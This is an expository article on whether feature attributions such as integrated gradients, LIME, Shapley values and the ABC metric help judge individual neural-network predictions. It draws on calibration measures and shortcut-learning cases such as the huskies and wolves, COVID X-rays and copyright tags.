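# Using feature attributions to judge whether a neural network's individual prediction can be trusted

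## What an attribution is and what it means to trust one prediction

A feature attribution is a set of numbers representing how much each part of an input contributed to one particular output of a machine-learning model. In a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software can lay the numbers over the picture as a heatmap. In a text, they are words or pieces of words. Researchers devised attributions largely for neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through layers of arithmetic with many learned weights and don't provide an explanation. Some researchers hoped that attributions would give people insight into the network and also let them decide whether to accept a particular answer.

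Doctors grade the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, calculated how much each pixel in one photograph contributed to a neural network's grade. The attribution was concentrated in a few small spots that looked like lesions. It was positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside, so the network seemed to be relying on the boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues expected specialists to use such maps to build trust in the network's predictions and to settle borderline grades. A specialist using this map with the photograph and the grade must decide whether to accept the grade or overrule it. The map is reassuring, but a wrong grade could come with a similar one, and she can't tell from the map how often that happens.

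### How the numbers come about

Judging whether a feature contributed to a result requires considering what the result would be without it. A network cannot process an input with a missing feature, so most methods need a baseline, a reference input that represents the feature's absence. For images, the baseline is usually all black. An attribution for the input $x$, relative to the baseline $x'$, is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$.

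The obvious candidate for $a_i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes a little. It fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, though $x$ produced the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

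$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A feature's attribution is the average slope along the line multiplied by how far the feature moves. In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. The distance is 2, so $x$ gets its full credit of 1.

Two features make it more interesting. Let $F = x_1 x_2$, with the input at (2, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). A point on the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The slope of $F$ in the direction of $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is $3\alpha$ on the line and averages 1.5; $x_1$ travels a distance of 2, so it receives 3. The slope in the direction of $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ travels 3, so it receives 3 as well. The two credits sum to 6, which is the output. This always works out: integrated gradients add up to $F(x) -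 F(x')$, a property that goes by the name of completeness. (Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would have given 6 and 6, twice what there is to share.)

Changing the baseline can change the attributions even when the function and the input stay the same. If we move the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the output there is still zero, but $x_1$ now has the same value in the baseline and the input, so it gets no credit and $x_2$ gets all 6. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this as useful flexibility. A bank explaining a refused loan, for example, can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own age, so that credit falls only on things the applicant could change. Sundararajan and Najmi grant that this flexibility also burdens whoever has to choose the baseline and interpret the result. With a black baseline, a pixel that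 is already black gets zero credit because its value matches the baseline, however much the network depends on its being black.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, including one whose internal workings can't be inspected. LIME divides the input into pieces a person can recognise, either words or patches of similar adjoining pixels. It then makes thousands of copies with random pieces removed, by deleting words or turning patches grey, and runs the classifier on each copy. The more a copy resembles the original, the more weight it gets. LIME fits a linear model to these weighted results. The model adds a fixed amount for each piece present, and these amounts are the attribution. Only a handful of pieces, ten for instance, can have a nonzero amount.

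The formula can fit poorly. If the classifier's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no formula of this kind will match it. Patches also can't explain every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which can't be explained by the presence or absence of any patch. We can at least measure how well the formula matches the classifier on the altered copies and show the user that figure.

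Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. To compute them for a prediction, we switch the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in some order, and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. We then average each feature's credit over all possible orders. In the multiplication example with baseline (0, 0), switching $x_1$ first changes nothing, since $2 \times 0 = 0$, and switching $x_2$ then raises the output to 6, so $x_2$ is credited with all 6. In the other order, $x_1$ is. Each feature therefore averages 3, as with integrated gradients. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and too many possible orders to go through them all, so in practice software has to sample or approximate.

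In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and Shapley values belong to one family, in which an explanation is a base value plus one number per feature. They also derived a weighting of the altered copies, different from LIME's own, that makes the linear fit return the Shapley values. Finally, they gave a proof that Shapley values are the only attributions in this family that satisfy three natural-looking conditions. One is that the attributions add up to the output. Another is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's attribution does not decrease.

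Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this does not settle which attribution is right, because "absent" can mean several things and each meaning yields its own Shapley values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in a missing feature: draw its value at random from the data, draw a value that fits the features still present, or draw one that respects the causal structure of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$, in data where an unusual $x$ always accompanies an unusual $y$. Drawing values that fit the features still present gives $x$ half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. They saw the same thing on real data, where a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten inputs but the other seven also got credit.

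Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when they use the same baseline. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign 180 and 36, and Shapley values assign 170 and 46. That difference is small, but for the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

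### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it highlights what a person would expect. The retina map is plausible because the highlighted spots are where a doctor would look, but establishing whether it is faithful requires tests on the network. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that this is hard because there are no perfect attribution scores to compare with, and an explanation that makes sense to people may not reflect how the model works.

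A faithful attribution can also look implausible to people. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. If that attribution is faithful, it has exposed a flaw in the network that a developer would want to know about.

Ribeiro and colleagues think only a full description of the model could be completely faithful, so they require only local faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must match how the model behaves near the input being explained. A feature that matters greatly there can hardly matter at all elsewhere. In the multiplication example, the credits (3, 3) and (0, 6) are both accurate, each for its own baseline, so anyone who calls an attribution faithful should be able to say what it compares the input with.

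### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction, which means relying on it enough to act on it, and trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. They proposed using a single explanation to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, and a chosen set of explanations to help them decide whether to trust a model. They tested both with simulated and human users.

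A network that grades 95 scans in 100 correctly may be good enough to use in a clinic, but knowing its accuracy does not help a specialist who is looking at one of the other five. A flawed model can also make a correct prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. If an attribution lists the ID number among the reasons for a diagnosis, something is wrong with the model, but the diagnosis may still be correct. Evidence that attributions help people catch bad models therefore does not by itself show that they help people catch bad predictions.

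A person should be surer before acting on a diagnosis than on a film recommendation, because a mistake would do more harm. The specialist therefore needs a way to tell how likely this one grade is to be right.

### Confidence, and why it can mislead

Networks already supply a number that looks like an answer. For each possible label a classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of them serves as the network's confidence in its prediction:

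$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 67%. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to about 87% but leaves the prediction the same. Confidence therefore depends heavily on the overall scale of the scores, which does not affect the predicted label.

A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. It is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the observed accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. They measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging each bin's gap between average confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number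 of predictions in the bin. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day had confidence well above their accuracy. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a network for putting high probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. In one run on a standard set of small pictures, the error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities became a worse guide to its accuracy.

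Temperature scaling, a simple way to improve calibration, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. This changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found several newer image networks underconfident on familiar kinds of pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. The old finding that networks are overconfident therefore no longer applies to all of them, but it still applies to some. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) asked models that handle both pictures and text to state their confidence in words. Most of the instruction-tuned and text-reasoning models had calibration errors above 0.25 in most settings, and their stated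 confidence was systematically too high.

Fixing the average does not rule out a confident mistake, for several reasons:

- Softmax only compares the labels on offer. A photograph of a cat, handed to the retina network, still gets a severity grade, and the confidences still sum to 1.
- Calibration on one kind of input may not survive a move to another. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence generally rises relative to accuracy as pictures become less like the training data. For one network, EVA, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction at all on heavily corrupted pictures. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for calibrating language models, improved matters on two sets of questions unlike its training problems but still left gaps between confidence and accuracy.
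- Calibration describes groups. If a network is perfectly calibrated, 5 in 100 of its predictions at 95% confidence are wrong, and those five carry the same number as the other 95. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling before it went looking for confident mistakes, precisely so that nobody could put them down to poor calibration.

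The last reason is the one that bears most directly on the specialist, and it calls for a different measure. Imagine a network that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every input. Its calibration is perfect, and it is no use whatever for deciding which predictions to doubt. The quantity that captures this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to a confidence score, it is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. Suppose instead that three correct predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. That makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, and the correct one has the higher score in five of them, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Since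 either measure can be good while the other is bad, papers such as *VL-Calibration* (2026) report both. (Medical papers often use AUROC for how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. That is the same arithmetic on different groups.)

A score that ranks predictions well makes selective prediction possible, in which the system answers only when the score is high enough and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Guo and colleagues, for example, wrote that a diagnostic network should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. For the five predictions above, a cut-off of 0.75 accepts two, both correct, and a cut-off of 0.55 accepts four, one of them wrong. Any proposal to judge single predictions by their attributions has to compete with this procedure, which needs no attributions and almost no extra computation.

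### What a pattern in an attribution can mean

People who propose using attributions for this purpose often speak of a good or suspicious "pattern", which can mean two things. It can mean the attribution's content, which is the set of features that get the credit. In the retina case, those features are lesions, and judging them takes someone who knows that lesions are what matters. "Pattern" can also mean the attribution's shape, such as how concentrated the credit is or how stable it stays when the input changes slightly. In the retina case, the credit is highly concentrated on a few pixels, which a program can measure without information about lesions.

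An attribution can be compact and stable even if the network relied on irrelevant features. A network that graded retinas from a clinic's stamp in the corner of the photograph would produce an attribution just as compact as one that used lesions, and perhaps a more stable one. Stability is also different from faithfulness. Gevaert and colleagues describe separate measures for how accurately an attribution reflects the model and for how well it withstands small, insignificant changes to the input. A method that returned the same map for every picture would score perfectly on the second measure but provide no information about the model.

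The shape of an attribution also depends on the baseline. In the multiplication example, the credit is spread evenly when the baseline is (0, 0) and falls entirely on one feature when it is (2, 0). A rule that accepts predictions with concentrated credit would therefore reject the output under the first baseline and accept it under the second. Anyone who builds a score from shape has to fix the method and the baseline first and keep to them.

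### The chain of inference

When the specialist looks at the highlighted lesions and signs off the grade, she relies on four claims:

1. The attribution is faithful: the network's output really did depend on those spots.
2. The credited features are good grounds for a grade.
3. An output that rests on good grounds is likely to be correct.
4. She draws the right conclusion from what she sees, and accepts or rejects accordingly.

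Any of these can fail while the others hold. The diabetes model whose seven unused inputs received credit is a failure of the first. The name "charles" is a failure of the second, and it also shows a problem with the third. It appeared in a question asking whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, which the network correctly labelled as a yes-or-no question. A user who rejected the label because of the silly reason would have rejected a correct answer.

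The third claim is the easiest to take for granted. Lesions are good grounds for a grade of either mild or severe disease, so a map that highlights lesions fits both. The map shows which pixels received credit for the grade, but not how the network got from those pixels to the grade. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method addresses neither the interactions between features nor the logic the network uses. The fourth claim concerns people, and it is easy to mistake their greater acceptance of predictions for success. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made users more willing to accept film recommendations, which is an improvement only if the additional recommendations they accepted were good.

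For a confidence score computed from the shape of an attribution to be useful, the measured shape only has to differ between correct and wrong predictions, on inputs like the one at hand, by enough to add information to softmax confidence. Nobody has to judge whether the features are sensible, and strictly speaking the attribution does not even have to be faithful.

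## The case for having a person read the attribution

A classifier learns only from its training data, but its users know things about the subject that the data may not contain. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for attributions because they let people use this knowledge to judge a prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu and then accept or reject the prediction.

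A person doesn't have to be a specialist to read an attribution. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, start from the premise that most people are experts at answering questions. Almost anyone can point to the important words in a question and explain their role, while nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of training questions to check that they represent the real world.

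### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually test a classifier by training it on part of their data and counting its mistakes on the rest. That count is a good guide to performance in use only if the test data resemble the data the classifier will be used on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. If developers collect all their data together and split it at random, both parts contain the shortcut, and relying on it improves the classifier's test score.

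Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. More questions from people he could see would have strengthened his reputation without revealing how he answered.

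20 newsgroups, a collection of posts from old internet discussion groups, contains a well-documented shortcut. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post by one of the method's inventors, describes a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 92.4% accuracy on held-back posts. The word "Posting", which is part of the message header, appeared in 21.6% of the training posts and almost 20% of the held-back posts. In each set, only two of the posts containing it were about Christianity. A classifier that uses "Posting" as a sign of atheism will therefore do very well on the test, but the word won't help it on a web page without such a header. The blog post includes LIME's attribution for one atheist message that the classifier labelled correctly. Deleting two header words, "Host" and "NNTP", lowered the predicted probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31, enough to reverse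 the label.

People don't easily spot this problem without attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroups without noticing it. That is not very surprising, because the mistakes are a poor place to look for a shortcut that mostly produces correct answers on this data.

A person who reads attributions can learn something about the classifier that she couldn't learn from any test score on the same data. This is hard to dispute, but the experiments differ on how much attributions help her judge an individual prediction.

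### A simulated reader

Ribeiro and colleagues ran one experiment on trust in single predictions, without human participants. They trained several kinds of classifier to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each set. They then randomly chose a quarter of the features to treat as untrustworthy, as if a knowledgeable user had recognised them as irrelevant. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it, and as trustworthy otherwise.

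Ribeiro and colleagues had a simulated user guess which predictions were trustworthy from attributions with at most ten features. With LIME, the user removed the untrustworthy features from LIME's linear formula and distrusted the prediction if the formula's output changed. The researchers compared LIME with three other ways of choosing the features. The Parzen method takes the gradient of a smooth approximation to the classifier, the greedy method removes the most influential features one at a time until the prediction changes, and the third picks features at random.

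They scored the simulated users by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy, and recall is the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. A perfect score is 100. The ranges below cover four classifiers on each set of reviews, with each score averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | The simulated user distrusts a prediction if | F1 |
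|---|---|---|
| LIME | the formula's answer changes without the untrustworthy features | 91.8 to 96.7 |
| Parzen | the formula's answer changes without the untrustworthy features | 81.7 to 94.3 |
| Greedy | any untrustworthy feature appears in the attribution | 45.0 to 58.1 |
| Random | any untrustworthy feature appears in the attribution | 14.2 to 14.8 |

The bottom two rows look worse than they should because their users followed a much stricter rule. Ten features picked at random will include at least one from the untrustworthy quarter about 94% of the time, so the user with random attributions distrusted nearly every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues chose that rule because neither method measures how much each feature contributed. The Parzen user followed the same rule as the LIME user, and LIME leads Parzen by 1.9 to 12.6 points. A user who trusts every prediction would also have been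 a useful comparison. If nine predictions in ten were trustworthy, that user would score about 95 without reading any attributions.

More seriously, the experiment never checks whether a prediction is correct. If a classifier calls a furious review positive because of permitted words, the experiment counts the prediction as trustworthy and scores the simulated user as right to trust it. A high F1 means that LIME's formula usually matches what the classifier would do without certain words, which is evidence that the formula is faithful to the classifier. The simulated user also starts with a perfect list of the bad features, whereas a real user has to recognise them.

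A second simulation, of choosing between models, did take correctness into account. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so it carried some information about the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and carried none. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other, too close to guide the choice, but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked the artificial features in them as untrustworthy and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those features. The user picked the more accurate classifier more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's.

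### Crowd workers and the newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues used the newsgroup posts again for a test with people. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on the same posts with many of the misleading features removed by hand. To estimate how well each would do in the real world, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
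|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the first classifier, which is barely better than chance on web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with explanations from both classifiers side by side, at most six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and document selection method had 100 workers. In every condition the workers were good at identifying the better classifier. They did best with LIME explanations and with documents chosen so that the explanations covered many important words without repeating each other. In the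 first version of the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues add that most workers explained their choice by saying that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

In a follow-up, workers improved the worse classifier by crossing out words they thought it should not use. Ten workers each looked at ten documents with ten-word explanations, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier on each worker's choices. In each of two more rounds, five new workers cleaned up each classifier from the previous round, which produced 250 classifiers by the end. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that the web pages existed. With well-chosen documents, each chain of workers removed 200 words on average. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these, and all of them chose 68. This is the best evidence in the paper for the argument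 from domain knowledge, since it shows that ordinary people largely agree on which words are irrelevant and are right often enough to improve a classifier.

Nobody asked the workers whether a particular document had the right label, and it isn't obvious how they should have used the explanations to answer. Suppose the attribution for a document gives most of the credit to "Posting". If the document is a newsgroup post, the label "atheism" is almost certainly correct, because 99% of the training posts containing that word were about atheism, but if it is a web page, the label is little better than a guess. The attribution could be the same in both cases, so the reader has to know whether "Posting" still predicts the label in documents from the same source. If it doesn't, she has learned little about the document and shouldn't conclude that the label is wrong, since even the original classifier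 was right about more than half of the web pages.

### Huskies and wolves

In the most famous of the three experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

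The experimenters showed ten of the wolf-or-husky classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

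The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3 after they saw the attributions, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The increase is impressive and hard to explain except by the attributions, which highlighted the snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. All the students saw the same bad classifier, so they might have lost just as much trust in a good one after looking at coloured patches. Being asked the same question twice could also have made some of them suspicious, and no group answered twice without seeing explanations. A controlled user study would need a good model as well as a bad one to show whether attributions help people recognise bad models or just make them more distrustful in general.

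The question was also about the classifier as a whole, and the attributions would not have helped much with the individual pictures. The ten pictures were a balanced set, presumably five of each animal. If so, the classifier labeled five pictures "wolf" because of snow, and four of them were wolves. A student who rejected every prediction based on snow would have rejected four correct answers to catch one mistake, which she could have found more easily by looking at the animal.

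### Shortcuts that people found in existing systems

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow before they began. The argument is more convincing when attributions expose a shortcut that nobody knew about. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports one in a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The paper compares a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that makes a linear decision from statistics about small patches of the picture. The two were almost equally good at ranking pictures with horses above pictures without. Average precision, which measures this, was 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older model.

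Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output back through the model, step by step, to the individual pixels. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. To confirm the finding, they removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model detected a horse.

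Relying on the tag is a serious flaw in the model, which would fail on ordinary photographs of horses. But it doesn't justify rejecting the label on a tagged picture from the collection, because the tag reliably indicates a horse there. A person can reject the label "horse" for the sports car with the tag by looking at the picture, without a heatmap.

The same work also shows that a person reading heatmaps one at a time can miss an artefact. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this filling, which in aeroplane pictures is mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. They found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps within each class. Plain blue at the edge of an aeroplane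 picture looks like sky, so perhaps nobody found it odd. Domain knowledge helps a reader notice a copyright tag, but it can also make an artefact look reasonable.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients on question-answering systems, including a network that answered questions about pictures with 61.1% accuracy. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the network correctly answered "very", but integrated gradients assigned much credit to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". The network gave the same answer when they asked how spherical the bricks were, and how fast the bricks were speaking. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, it kept more than half of its accuracy.

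The researchers used the attributions to predict what would break the network. Words such as "not", "many" and "what" seemed to matter far more than they should, so the researchers put phrases made of such words, including "in not a lot of words", in front of each question. Each of three phrases cut accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. Accuracy was 19% when a question counted as answered only if the answer stayed correct with all three. By the same count, accuracy was 46.9% with three similar phrases made of words that had received little credit, such as "tell me". In a system that answers questions about tables, phrases like the first three cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while harmless phrases cut it to 27.1%. These results show that the attributions were informative about the networks and that the networks were fragile.

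Mudrakarta and colleagues also suggest showing attributions to end users, because knowing which words a system ignored can help someone decide whether to trust its response. They did not test this on users, and their own examples give the idea mixed support. The answer about the bricks was right despite the poor reasons behind it, as was the label for the Charles Oakley question. When someone asked the table system which nation had won the most gold medals, the word "gold" caused it to pick the first row. That answer was also right, because the table happened to list the nations in order. The explanation is more useful in this case because the user can check whether the table is sorted by gold medals, although she finds the answer herself in doing so.

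One of their results concerns single predictions. They took 1,000 cases in which a reading-comprehension network had answered correctly before someone added a misleading sentence to the passage. The added sentence changed the answer in 508 of them. The attempts to mislead the network failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that had been judged important by its attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise. Attributions therefore gave some information about how easily a particular answer could be changed, but not about whether it was correct, since all 1,000 were correct to begin with.

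A case from medicine is much closer to the retina specialist's. In 2020 many groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such systems from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while more than 100,000 X-rays of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. They did well on held-back X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

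DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines to see what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. This raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the infected patient, dividing the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

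A doctor who learned this about an X-ray on her own screen would have good reason to ignore the network's output, provided she knew that her hospital's markers had no connection with the disease. This is the best case for judging a single prediction by its reasons, largely because exchanging the markers showed how strongly this output depended on them. Ignoring the output would still leave her without a diagnosis. The next map might also reveal less, since some of the maps from these networks highlighted the lungs. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where he was studying, that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," he said. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the audit covered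 hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays, far more than a doctor could examine for one patient.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at hospitals they weren't trained on. If the disease is more common in one sex everywhere, a network could rely on sex and still pass the test. The researchers see this as a reason to require explanations before any clinical use. This is reasonable, but a heatmap might not expose the shortcut either, because signs of sex may lie in the same parts of the image as signs of disease.

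Other shortcuts have no location for a map to highlight because they are properties of the whole picture, like the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that infected and uninfected patients' X-rays in one public collection, COVIDx, differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers trained separate networks to detect each property, then checked whether the networks' outputs could distinguish infected from uninfected patients. Three other collections, which medical professionals had put together, had no such differences. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason why so few radiology models were fit for clinical use. To address this, it presented tools that check and standardise X-rays before anyone trains a model on them, and that select a smaller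 number for people to review by hand.

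## The case for computing a confidence score from attributions

Reading a heatmap takes time, and even an expert may not notice what is wrong with it. A program could instead compute an attribution for every prediction and reduce each one to a confidence score. The score is worth the extra work only if it catches mistakes that softmax confidence misses.

### The attribution-based confidence metric

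Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score of this kind, ABC for short. They start from the idea that an answer deserves less confidence if small changes to the input easily overturn it. Nobody can try every small change to a picture, because there are too many pixels, and most of the changes would have no effect anyway. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Jha and colleagues found that a few features had far higher attributions than the rest. They therefore use the attributions to choose which features to change:

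1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of each feature for the predicted label, relative to a baseline of all zeros.
2. Divide each attribution by the value of its feature, ignore the sign, and scale the results so that they sum to 1. This gives each feature a probability:

$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

3. Make many copies of the input, resetting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
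4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original label.

An input might have four features whose ratios are 3, 1, 1 and 0, so that the probabilities of choosing them are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. If each copy has one feature reset, and only resetting the first feature changes the label, then 60% of the copies lose the label and the score is 0.4. Choosing among the four features with equal probability would have given a score of 0.75. Jha and colleagues call the result a conservative estimate because using the attributions concentrates the test on the features most likely to change the prediction.

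The paper's instructions can also be read to mean that the program decides separately whether to reset each feature, so it may reset several in one copy. The example still gives 0.4, provided the last three features can't change the label even together. The two readings give different scores when one feature can make up for the loss of another. Suppose two features each have a 0.5 probability of being reset, and the label changes only if both are. Resetting one feature at a time gives a perfect score of 1, while deciding separately resets both in a quarter of the copies and gives 0.75.

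On either reading, a copy has one feature reset on average, which would hardly ever change the label of a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. The experiments on photographs presumably reset many at once. In the paper's opening illustration, Jha and colleagues take a picture of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and mask the features with the top 0.2% of attributions, then the top 4%. The label stays the same. They then paste in a patch designed to change the label to "banana". The patch works, but the label goes back to "yawl" for many of the masked copies.

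ABC needs only the trained network. Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples held back from training, and other methods need the training data or several networks. Jha and colleagues point out that privacy or security rules may keep such data from the people who use the network.

### Why the score divides by the feature's value

Jha and colleagues justify the ratio $A_j/x_j$ with a theorem that it approximately equals the sensitivity of the output to the feature, meaning the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes a little. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the ratio is the average slope between the baseline and the input. The theorem then means that the average slope is close to the slope at the input, which is true if the output is roughly linear.

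The function $F = x_1 x_2$ shows what happens otherwise. At (2, 3) both attributions are 3, so the ratios are 1.5 and 1, half the true sensitivities of 3 and 2. The ratios are too small because the proof counts only the change in a feature's own attribution. When $x_1$ rises, the attributions of both features rise at a rate of 1.5, since their product is split equally between them. The proof omits the rise in the attribution of $x_2$, which comes from the interaction between the features. The error is harmless in this case because the ratios and the sensitivities give the same probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4.

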